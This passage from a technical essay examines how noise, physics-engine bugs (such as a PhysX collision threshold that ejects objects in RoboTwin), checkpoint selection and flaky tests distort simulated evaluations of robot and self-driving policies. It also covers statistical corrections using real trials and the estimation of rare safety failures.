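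The training noise discussed so far only makes an existing gradient harder to estimate. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) argues that in some chaotic systems the reward landscape, meaning the expected return as a function of the policy's weights, has no gradient to estimate, even if the computer makes no rounding errors.

Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. In a chaotic system, a small change δ in the state grows like δ · exp(λ*t*), while discounting shrinks its effect on the return like exp(*t* ln γ). Multiplying the two gives

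δ · exp((λ + ln γ)*t*)

If λ is smaller than −ln γ, the effects fade and their sum is proportional to δ. If λ is larger, they grow until the difference between the two runs is as large as the system allows. With γ = 0.99, −ln γ is about 0.010. A difference that doubles every ten steps has a λ of 0.069, well above that threshold.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a state between −1 and 1 that the policy multiplies by a number θ at every step. The cost at each step is the state's distance from zero. If θ is above 1, a state that starts at exactly zero stays there, and the total cost is zero. From any other start, the state moves away from zero until it reaches the boundary and stays there. If the state doubles every ten steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a starting difference of 10⁻⁷ raises the total cost from zero to about 11, out of a possible 100. A tenfold smaller difference,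 10⁻⁸, still raises it to about 8.

In general, they show that under their assumptions, a change of δ in the starting state changes the return by at most a constant times δ^α, where α = −ln γ/λ. In this example, α is about 0.145, so making δ a million times smaller may reduce the change in the return only about sevenfold. When the change shrinks this slowly, its ratio to δ grows without limit as δ shrinks, so the return has no slope at that point. They extend the result to changes in the policy's weights.

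However, the theory assumes an infinite number of steps. Wang and colleagues state that the objective is smooth if the number of steps is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. A bowl task that ends after 240 steps meets the first condition, but contact may break the second, for example when a resting object suddenly starts to slide. A smooth objective can still be too steep for its gradient to be useful. If a small difference doubles every ten steps, it grows about 17 million times over 240 steps, so the gradient may describe the return only for extremely small changes to the weights.

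The main theorems also cover only deterministic policies, whereas training usually samples actions at random. Averaging over random actions can smooth the objective, although Wang and colleagues give an example of a stochastic policy whose objective is still not smooth. The theorems set an upper limit on how fast the return can change, so a positive λ does not prove that a particular task is this irregular. The paper therefore includes a method for estimating the smoothness around a given policy from samples. If training fails in an irregular region, making the simulator deterministic will not solve the problem.

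### Choosing the best checkpoint

Even if training goes well, the score of the best-scoring checkpoint tends to overstate its true success rate, just as the score from the best evaluation seed does. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 90%, and each is tested on 500 independent episodes. The standard error of each score is 1.34 percentage points, and the highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the highest score will average about 92.1%.

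In practice, checkpoints also differ in quality. The table gives the best and final scores for Jiang and colleagues' small policy on each LIBERO suite, with 500 episodes per score. The last column estimates the average gap between best and final scores if there had been ten equally good checkpoints with a true success rate halfway between the two scores.

| LIBERO suite | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Gap | Gap expected from luck |
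|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 98.2% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Object | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Goal | 98.8% | 94.8% | 4.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Long | 92.4% | 88.0% | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |

Luck could explain the gaps between the best and final checkpoints on Spatial and Object. The gaps on Goal and Long are two to three times as large as expected from luck alone, so the best checkpoints there probably were better. Jiang and colleagues describe choosing the best checkpoint this way as selection on the test set, because LIBERO has no separate episodes for making that choice. On CALVIN, choosing the best checkpoint raised the average number of completed tasks by at most 0.09 out of five.

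In the Breakout experiment, reporting each network's best score instead of its final one raised the GPU group's average from 126.5 to 141.9. Scores varied between tests because the networks changed, not because the test episodes were random. Except in the game-randomness group, every test used the same 100 starting positions and no random actions, yet scores on individual starting positions rose and fell sharply between consecutive tests. In the group that varied the sampling of past experience, one network's best score was over 200, which accounts for that group's large spread of best scores. Such a high score may be specific to those 100 starting positions.

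Researchers can avoid the upward bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of initial states and then testing it on new ones. Noise can still make them choose a worse checkpoint, but it no longer inflates the score they report.

### Does randomness make a policy more robust?

Some randomness in training prevents brittle solutions. In a deterministic game, an agent can succeed by memorizing a sequence of actions without reacting to what it sees. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier Atari studies that found this problem and tested remedies, including repeating actions at random.

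Liang and colleagues' experiments show how badly a policy can fail when it encounters variation that was missing from its training. In one simulated task, the robot sees a brief cue and has to cross a passage six to nine seconds later. All the policies trained at ten observations per second. One with a common type of recurrent memory succeeded in 92% of tests at that rate, but in only 4% at five observations per second and 50% when the intervals between observations were irregular.

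Domain randomization addresses this kind of weakness. If friction changes from episode to episode, a grasp that works only at one value earns less reward on average than a grasp that works across the range. The benefit depends on whether the range includes the conditions the robot will meet. If the range is too wide, the policy may be slower or less precise because it was also trained for conditions that never occur.

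Numerical noise is a poor substitute for deliberate variation in training, because nobody chooses its size or where it acts. While an arm moves through empty space, rounding may shift it by less than a micrometre, far too little to prepare a policy for a bowl a centimetre out of place. During a collision, the same rounding error can scatter objects by several centimetres, but that scatter need not resemble the effects of real differences in friction or mass.

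Deliberate variation also doesn't make runs less repeatable, because seeded generators can reproduce it. The claim that randomness improves robustness therefore supports randomizing the scene deliberately rather than tolerating non-deterministic arithmetic.

Training without random variation in timing can still produce a robust policy. Liang and colleagues also built a memory that uses the measured time between observations to update its contents. They trained it at the same fixed rate of ten observations per second, and it succeeded in 97.3% of the passage tests at that rate and 96.7% at five per second.

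## Can a perfectly repeatable score still be wrong?

A simulator can produce exactly the same result every time and still have errors in its physics. Genesis and MJX showed no measurable variation in Zhang and colleagues' collision test, but they matched the real cubes less closely than ManiSkill did. With SimuGuard, Zhou and colleagues found a more damaging case, a physics-engine error that turns successful episodes into failures.

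### A can that leaves its basket at 22 metres per second

In one RoboTwin episode, the policy LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. The can drifts at 0.2 metres per second, and PhysX reports no overlap between it and the basket wall. One physics step (4 milliseconds) later, PhysX reports the can 27.5 millimetres inside the wall. The solver pushes the two apart within that step, and the can leaves at 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. It flies out of the basket, and the success check records a failure. A video shows the can flying but not what launched it, because the overlap and the launch both happen between two camera frames.

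Solid objects cannot overlap, so a physics engine that finds an overlap has to remove it. By default, PhysX does this almost at once. Zhou and colleagues recorded 99 such events on the can task, with a median overlap of 21.5 millimetres. To remove that much overlap in 4 milliseconds, the objects have to separate at 5.4 metres per second. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and spreads the removal over several steps.

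To compare the two engines, they placed the same can in the basket in 300 poses. In nearly all of them, the can actually overlapped the wall or floor. With RoboTwin's settings, PhysX threw the can out of place in 91% of poses and MuJoCo in 5%. Making the can ten times heavier hardly changed the PhysX rate, but capping PhysX's separation speed for overlapping bodies at 0.1 metres per second reduced it to zero.

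Zhou and colleagues call motion a "contact artifact" if it starts at a contact and neither gravity nor the robot's touch can explain it.

### The threshold behind the false overlap

The can never entered the wall. When the step began, the two parts that supposedly overlapped were 21 millimetres apart, and the can typically moves less than a millimetre in such a step.

PhysX represents the can and the basket as sets of small convex pieces. It measures the distance between two pieces with an algorithm called GJK, which builds a triangle from differences between points on the two pieces and refines it until it finds the closest pair. If the triangle has practically no area, GJK drops one corner and continues with a line segment. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, does this whenever

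|*ab* × *ac*|² ≤ 2⁻²³

Here *ab* and *ac* are two sides of the triangle, measured in metres, and the length of their cross product is twice the triangle's area. For a right triangle whose short sides both have length *L*, the left-hand side is *L*⁴. PhysX therefore rejects every such triangle whose short sides are less than about 1.9 centimetres long, roughly the size of the pieces that make up the basket's thin wall.

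After a rejection, the algorithm can stop too early and return two points that are not the closest. PhysX may then choose a face on the wrong side of a piece and report an overlap equal to the gap plus the thickness of the piece. Since version 5.4.0, the threshold has been 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects the same kind of triangle only if its sides are shorter than about a third of a millimetre.

To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues wrote a short program that passes recorded positions directly to PhysX's contact code, without running the simulator. It reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. Changing only the threshold removed all 20 and left the depths of four real overlaps unchanged.

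They then changed the threshold inside the simulator and ran RoboTwin's scripted demonstration, which receives the exact position of every object, on 60 seeds per task. The number of demonstrations with an artifact fell from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on a task of stacking three bowls. They needed new runs rather than replays because the threshold also affects ordinary contacts during grasping, so a replay with the new threshold drifts from the recording long before the can reaches the basket.

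The fault also affects which scenes enter the benchmark, because RoboTwin skips a seed if its own demonstration fails. On the can task, 16 of the 22 skipped demonstrations contained an artifact. When the separation speed was limited to 1 metre per second, 13 of those 16 passed.

### How many failures contain an artifact

SimuGuard looks for an object that has just touched something, gains at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step, and then travels at least 4 centimetres. It discards the event if a fall or a push from the robot could explain the speed.

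On five RoboTwin tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of its 146 failures did. HyVLA, a vision-language-action model, showed the same pattern, with artifacts in 6 of its 10 failures on the container tasks and in none of its 38 failures on six other tasks.

An artifact in a failed episode does not prove that the policy would otherwise have succeeded. LingBot-VA also succeeded in 19 episodes with an artifact, partly because a can may land back in the basket. Running the policies again with the smaller threshold is a more direct test:

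| Policy and tasks | Released engine | Repaired engine |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, five container tasks | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| HyVLA, five container tasks | 269 of 300 | 290 of 300 |
| LingBot-VA, 39 other tasks | 721 of 780 | 719 of 780 |

The repair reduced the number of container episodes with an artifact from 12 to 0 for LingBot-VA and from 40 to 1 for HyVLA. LingBot-VA's gain of nine successes is weaker evidence on its own. Of the 83 seeds run in both engines, LingBot-VA succeeded on eight only in the repaired engine and on two only in the released one. If the repair had no effect, a split of those ten seeds at least this favorable to the repaired engine would occur about 5% of the time. HyVLA's larger sample and the near disappearance of the artifacts make chance an unlikely explanation for the overall improvement.

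### Why more episodes do not remove the error

Suppose a policy's true success rate is 89% in the faulty engine and 98% in the repaired one. Running 10,000 episodes in the faulty engine gives a 95% interval of about 88.4–89.6%, which is narrow but well below 98%. New seeds put the can in new places, but every run uses the same threshold, so the share of cans that fly out settles at a fixed value above zero.

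Testing two policies on the same seeds cancels the error only if both policies lose the same number of successes to it. SimuGuard flagged 23% of LingBot-VA's episodes on the container tasks and 10% of HyVLA's. HyVLA's reported lead of 90.0% to 83.1% therefore reflects both a difference between the policies and a difference in how often the engine ejected their objects.

### Four ways to rescore the same episodes

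Once the flagged episodes are known, simple arithmetic limits how far the score could move. Let *S* be the number of successes in *N* episodes, *A* the number of flagged episodes and *S*_A the number of successes among them. If only flagged episodes could have ended differently, the success rate without artifacts lies between

(*S* − *S*_A)/*N* and (*S* − *S*_A + *A*)/*N*

LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes on the container tasks. Of its 59 flagged episodes, 19 were successes. The bounds are therefore 197/260 = 75.8%, if every flagged episode fails, and 256/260 = 98.5%, if every one succeeds. For HyVLA they are 86.0% and 96.0%. Zhou and colleagues compare four ways of choosing a single figure:

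| Score | Treatment of flagged episodes | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | keep the recorded outcome | every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | replay the recorded actions while limiting the ejection speed | the policy would have chosen the same actions without the ejection | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Exclusion | drop them | flagged episodes are as hard as the rest | 98.0% | 95.6% |
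| Closed loop | run all episodes again with the limit on throughout | the limit changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

The closed-loop assumption clearly fails on one task, putting an object in a basket. LingBot-VA's success rate on that task fell from 90% to 50% with the limit on, although only two of the 20 original episodes contained an artifact.

Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay score. The replay limits one object's separation speed for 0.3 seconds around the artifact. The same limit changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without artifacts. In the replays, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 flagged failures passed, but 10 of its 19 flagged successes failed. The result depends on the details of the limit, since applying it to every object until the end of the episode gives 91.9% instead of 87.3%.

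Exclusion came closer to the results from the repaired engine, where LingBot-VA succeeded in 98% of new episodes and HyVLA in 97%. The comparison is rough because the new runs weighted the five tasks differently. The replay scores may be low because the limit slows the ejection but leaves the false overlap in place, so the object still gets a push it should not get.

### Does the repaired ranking match a real robot?

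Zhou and colleagues also tested five models on a real two-armed robot, with ten trials on each of three tasks:

| Model | Released engine | Repaired engine | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 10 of 30 |

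Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely, rose from 0.40 with the released engine to 0.97 with the repaired one. This increase supports the repair less strongly than it appears to, because the rankings depend on very small differences. On the real robot, LingBot-VA's lead over HyVLA is four successes in 30, only about 1.2 standard errors. In the repaired engine, one episode separates HyVLA from LingBot-VLA. HyVLA later succeeded in 196 of another 200 episodes there, which raises its total to 96.7%, moves it ahead of LingBot-VLA, and lowers the correlation to about 0.87. The models tested on the robot had also received extra training on real demonstrations, so they were not exactly the same policies as those tested in simulation.

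On RoboDojo, removing the artifacts did not change the ranking of the eight models tested. The correlation with published real-robot success rates stayed at 0.81, so artifacts do not explain the remaining disagreement with those rates there.

The effect on other benchmarks was mostly small. After human review, π₀.₅'s score on RoboLab moved from 28.1% to 28.5%. Even plainly wrong physics can leave a score almost unchanged. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored initial states, objects start up to 37.7 millimetres inside the floor or table, and MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.8 metres per second. The objects come to rest before the policy acts, and π₀.₅ scored 96.2% from these states and 94.8% from the others.

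SimuGuard is also much less reliable outside RoboTwin. On RoboTwin's can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, but on RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flags were real artifacts. Zhou and colleagues repaired the cause of the artifacts only on RoboTwin. RoboDojo's GPU physics also produces false contacts, but through code that does not use the faulty threshold. On RoboLab, they found objects that stick to an open gripper or pass through it, and they have not repaired that fault either.

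### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Repairing a simulation engine removes only the faults someone has found. Real trials can measure the combined effect of all its faults, including unknown ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* using prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few trustworthy measurements.

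The researcher draws *n* + *N* scenes at random, simulates the policy in all of them, and runs it on the real robot in *n* of them. Let *f*ᵢ be the simulated score in scene *i* and *Y*ᵢ the real one. The estimate of real performance is

(1/(*n* + *N*)) · Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) · Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)

where the first sum covers all the scenes and the second only those with a real trial. The second term, called the rectifier, is the average amount by which the simulator was wrong. Suppose a policy succeeds in 89% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 of them, the researcher also runs the real robot, which succeeds 41 times (82%), while the simulated robot succeeds 45 times (90%). The rectifier is −8 points, so the corrected estimate is 81%.

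On average the estimate is correct however bad the simulator is, because the expected simulated score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A bad simulator instead makes the estimate less precise. If *N* is much larger than *n*, the variance is approximately

Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*

compared with Var(*Y*)/*n* for the *n* real trials alone. The simulator helps only if *Y* − *f* varies less than *Y* does. When real and simulated scores have the same variance, this requires a correlation between them of more than 0.5.

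Badithela and colleagues also compute a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials. Their program bets against each candidate value of the true average, much as N-SCORE bets on a policy, and rules out a candidate if the winnings grow large enough. The remaining values form the interval. The guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, but it requires scores with known limits, such as 0 and 1, and scenes drawn independently from the distribution of interest.

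### What the correction saved

They tested SureSim with a robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a matching scene in ManiSkill and made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. For the additional simulations, they used up to about 2,100 objects from RoboCasa. They evaluated two policies. One had learned from demonstrations with a single object, a tomato, and the other was π₀, a general robot model with extra training on seven objects. Scores included partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp, and each test used 60 pairs of real and simulated results.

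| Test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a tomato | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the last row, π₀ scored 98% on the real robot, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The simulated scores varied in ways unrelated to the real ones, so subtracting them added noise.

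Adding simulations also stops helping after a while, because the rectifier depends on only 60 real results. In the tomato test, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. When Badithela and colleagues reused simulated objects to reach 50,000 extra results for π₀, the interval stopped narrowing at the width set by the real trials.

Random variation in the policy or the simulator makes the correction less efficient. If a policy samples its actions, a simulated attempt may fail where the real one succeeds, even if the simulated physics is perfect, and this lowers the correlation between simulated and real results. Badithela and colleagues therefore used the same random seed for simulated and real attempts, and for each real starting position they averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions.

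The experiment by Badithela and colleagues does not fully meet the condition that all scenes come from one distribution, because the additional objects came from a separate collection. In the test with four starting positions, π₀ averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.772 on the additional ones. Putting these averages into the formula gives an estimate of about 0.78, but π₀ averaged 0.825 on the real robot. The researchers note that no sufficiently large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

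A related method, control variates, multiplies the simulated scores by a coefficient estimated from the data, so that an uninformative simulator gets little weight. Badithela and colleagues caution that the method's usual confidence intervals can be too narrow in small samples. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies the idea to training, where simply mixing simulated and real data fails if the simulator is severely biased.

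Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, note that corrections of this kind work best when the simulator is close to reality. They propose using simulators to decide how much weight each real trial gets, so that even an inaccurate simulator can help if its predictions carry some information. However, unequal weights can introduce their own bias, and the paper proves that the weighted average beats the ordinary one only when it reduces variance by more than the square of that bias.

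### Learned video models as simulators

Some researchers replace the physics engine with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policy reacts to the predicted images, so the test remains closed loop. A world model has no contact solver or collision threshold, but it can predict events that would not happen in reality.

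The direction of the bias differs between models. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The Veo model ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), the tasks were easier in both models tested than on the real robot, although that comparison had only five real trials per policy and task.

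*ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success rates across three policies and four tasks. Its training data includes failed actions, because a model trained on too few failures tends to overestimate how often policies succeed. But a high correlation does not rule out bias, since predictions that are all 20 points too low can still have a correlation of 1 with the real success rates.

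*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models using 324,000 short generated segments, joined into complete episodes of about 20 to 30 segments each. The models' agreement with real-robot results depended more on whether they kept following the robot's actions over a long episode than on short-term image quality.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, making a world model look more accurate than it is. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares the predictions of an earlier model, Ctrl-World, with known outcomes in 240 episodes. Ctrl-World predicted success in 26 episodes that had failed, and about 76% of its predicted successes were correct. Overall, it overestimated the success rate by 5.4 points, which implies that it also predicted failure in 13 episodes that had succeeded. It was therefore wrong in 39 episodes, or 16%, three times as many as the overall error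 suggests. The known outcomes came from a physics simulator, not a real robot, so a world model that predicted a failure caused by a false contact in the simulator would have counted as accurate.

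## Can simulated tests measure safety?

Questions about a robot's safety are usually about events that almost never happen. A 97% success rate is easy to measure because three episodes in a hundred fail. But a robot that strikes a person in one episode out of 10,000 has an 82% chance of completing all 2,000 episodes of a LIBERO evaluation without striking anyone.

### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent episodes, it gets through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record becomes a 5% accident:

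(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a household robot that moves 20 bowls a day would drop about 22 a year. One failure in the 1,000 episodes raises the bound to 0.47%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

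The episodes have to be independent. If the simulator and the policy are deterministic, 1,000 repeats from one initial state are one sample, and with *n* = 1 the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. If the runs do vary, 1,000 repeats without a failure show that failure from that state is rare, but they don't show how often the policy fails when a bowl starts a few centimetres further away.

The bound also applies only to conditions the simulator generates and failures it can produce. A million episodes without a failure in a simulated kitchen with no people give no information about how often the arm would hit someone.

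### Estimating a rare rate

Putting an upper limit on a rate takes fewer episodes than measuring it. The standard error of a measured rate, divided by the rate itself, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / *p* ≈ 1/√(*np*)

The product *np* is the expected number of failures, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million episodes. One of the driving setups described below averages 5.6 minutes per test, so a million tests would take one computer more than ten years.

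### Driving tests that pass and fail without any change

Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others when neither the test nor the program has changed. Researchers have measured flakiness more thoroughly in tests of self-driving software than in tests of robot arms.

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues repeated scenes with cars and pedestrians in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Road users strayed from their average paths by up to 59 centimetres. The researchers considered 1 centimetre acceptable, but CARLA stayed within that limit only if the computer ran at 75% load or less and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

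A 1-centimetre deviation hardly matters when a car passes a pedestrian at a distance of a metre, but it can decide the result when the gap is 5 millimetres. The share of flaky tests therefore depends on how many tests end close to the pass/fail limit. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1–5% of tests were flaky, depending on how the researchers defined a failure, and that they removed those tests from their dataset.

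Amini, Naseri and Nejati made the first systematic study of the problem in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). They generated random road scenes for five combinations of simulator and driving software and ran each scene ten times. Four combinations had 1,000 scenes each, and the slowest, Transfuser, had 100. The table gives the share of scenes in which the car met a requirement in some runs and broke it in others.

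| Simulator and driving software | Stay in lane | Keep clear of vehicles | Keep clear of static objects | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, single-lane road without traffic | 0.9% | – | – | – |

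The same BeamNG driver appears in the last two rows, so the simulator alone does not determine the rate. The rates also include the effects of any variation in the driving software, such as in how long a neural network takes to process an image.

Amini and colleagues compared one run per scene with ten to see how much flakiness affects a search for failures. With Pylot, single runs found 19 scenes out of 1,000 in which the car came too close to another vehicle, and ten runs found 66. But in the time it takes to run 1,000 scenes ten times, an engineer could run 10,000 different scenes once, which at the single-run rate would have produced about 190 failures. Repeats are therefore a poor way to find more failures, although they are needed to learn how often a particular scene fails.

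Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. With CARLA's built-in controller, ten runs found 645 scenes with a vehicle too close, and single runs found none. Only 66 of those scenes changed verdict between runs, so the other 579 should have failed in every run, including the first. For each of the four requirements in BeamNG, the number of scenes that failed at least once equals the number that changed verdict, which would mean that no scene failed all ten times. That is unlikely, because single runs found almost as many failures as ten runs on two of the requirements. The BeamNG rates of changed verdicts may therefore include scenes that always fail.

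Two of the researchers also watched videos of 40 flaky scenes. The simulation broke the laws of physics in only one, where the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 others, the controller became unstable and, for example, made the car spin around. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences between runs, such as a car hitting another vehicle in some runs and missing it in others. Discarding flaky tests would remove many of these near misses, which are among the most informative cases for safety.

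*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) isolates the simulator better than earlier work, because the researchers chose driving software whose randomness they could control. They cut CARLA's standard benchmark routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each ten times. In 40 scenarios (31.3%), the number of violations differed between runs. A scenario counts as flaky under this definition even if it always fails, for example with one collision in some runs and two in others. In MetaDrive, a simpler driving simulator, repeated runs of each of the 200 scenarios gave identical trajectories once the researchers had corrected a fault by setting up the environment afresh before each scenario.

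Collisions with other vehicles varied most in CARLA. At one four-way junction, the car passed safely in one run, hit a red car in another, got stuck facing it in a third, and got stuck and then hit several vehicles in a fourth. In the most variable scenario, a bug let the car drive through a solid street barrier in every run. Its motion looked the same each time, but CARLA's collision counter reported between zero and five collisions. The study used an older CARLA release, and Osikowicz and colleagues say the developers claim that later releases are more deterministic.

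One recommendation is to check at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each before an experiment, which takes about 25 hours. Ten runs can still miss an intermittent fault. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is only 65% for ten runs and reaches 95% at 29. Checking a repair to the same standard also takes 29 runs, because ten runs would all be clean 35% of the time even if the fault were still there.

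### Importance sampling

Engineers can measure a rare rate with far fewer episodes if they simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of condition *x* in normal use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Each outcome *Y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, gets the weight *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ):

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) · Σ *Y*ᵢ · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

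The expected value is correct because condition *x* turns up with probability *q*(*x*), and multiplying that by the weight gives *p*(*x*). This only requires *q* to be above zero wherever a failure can happen.

For example, a pedestrian might step out late in one episode out of 1,000, and the car might hit the pedestrian in 10% of those episodes and in no others. The true collision rate is then 1 in 10,000. If the test makes the pedestrian step out late in half of all episodes, about 5% of episodes end in a collision, and each collision gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Estimating the true rate with a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 1,900 episodes instead of a million.

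The saving depends on knowing where failures occur. Suppose the car also hits a pedestrian in one out of every 100,000 ordinary episodes, which raises the true rate by about a tenth. The test contains only 950 ordinary episodes, so there is a 99% chance that it includes none of these collisions. If it includes one, that collision has a weight of almost 2 and raises the estimate to more than ten times the true rate. The margin of error can therefore be narrow because a kind of failure never occurred in the test.

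The method also needs *p*, the frequency of each condition in the real world. If pedestrians step out late twice as often as the engineers assumed, the estimate is half what it should be, and running more simulations does not reveal the mistake.

Numerical non-determinism needs no weight of its own, since it affects the test as it would an ordinary simulated evaluation. However, the estimate is wrong if engineers treat failures and successes differently afterwards. If they rerun each collision in the example and keep only those that recur, they count 1% of the late steps instead of 10%, and the estimated rate is a tenth of the true one. If they run every episode ten times and count it as a failure when any run fails, the estimated rate is 6.5 times the true one.

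### Searching for failures

An adaptive search looks for failures without estimating how common they are. The program scores each test by how close it came to breaking a requirement, for instance by the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian, and then varies the tests with the smallest gaps. A search that finds 50 collisions in 1,000 tests does not show that the car crashes in 5% of journeys, because the program chose those tests for their danger. Finding no collisions does not give a bound of 3/*n* on the crash rate either, because the tests are neither independent nor drawn from the conditions of normal use.

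In a noisy simulator, the search for dangerous scenes also picks out runs that went badly by chance. Suppose the car leaves an average gap of 1 metre in each of 1,000 scenes, with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres between runs of the same scene. If each scene is run once, the smallest gap will be about 3 centimetres on average. The search will rank that scene as the most dangerous, but a rerun will typically give a gap of about a metre, because the scene is no more dangerous than the others.

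A search for failures can also exploit errors in a simulator's physics, which may recur identically on every run. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running the search on several simulators and favouring failures on which they agree. Agreement makes it less likely that a fault in one simulator caused the failure, but favouring it could also exclude real failures that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

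### When a found failure does not replay

A failure that disappears on the second attempt may still be real. Engineers who recorded the episode with a tool such as SimuGuard can replay the original motion and check whether the physics was plausible. To learn how often the policy fails from that starting point, they have to run it again in closed loop. If 29 reruns all pass, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure occurs in less than about 10% of runs. Even a few percent risk of hitting a person in that situation could be unacceptable.

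Engineers can also look for a shorter test that fails more reliably. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test, runs what is left, and keeps the smaller version if it still fails. It stops when removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear. If the test is flaky, a pass might mean that the removed part was necessary, or just that the failure did not happen that time.

In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) run each shortened test several times and compare the type and statistics of its failures with those of the original test. A faster version makes cuts provisionally and repeats runs only when it needs to confirm them. They tested the method on an industrial elevator controller that uses a randomized algorithm, and on a small wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator, where most of the variation came from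 the simulator and the communication between programs.

The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing parts of the run that added random effects unrelated to the failure. The result also fits the fact that small differences have less time to grow in a shorter run. But the higher failure rate applies only to the shortened test, so it can't replace the original test's rate in an estimate of risk. Engineers should also measure the shortened test's failure rate on new runs, as they would re-evaluate a checkpoint chosen by its score.

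### Safety costs in reinforcement learning

Developers can include safety in training by giving the agent a cost as well as a reward. In the CRAX tasks of Tomilin and colleagues, an agent may incur a cost when it hits an obstacle, exceeds a speed limit or leaves the permitted region. The usual objective is to maximize the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit *d*:

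maximize E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

Here *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and cost at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor. One common algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training. If the measured cost is above the limit, λ rises and the policy becomes more cautious. When serious accidents are rare, most batches of experience contain none, so λ falls and the policy takes more risks until the next accident.

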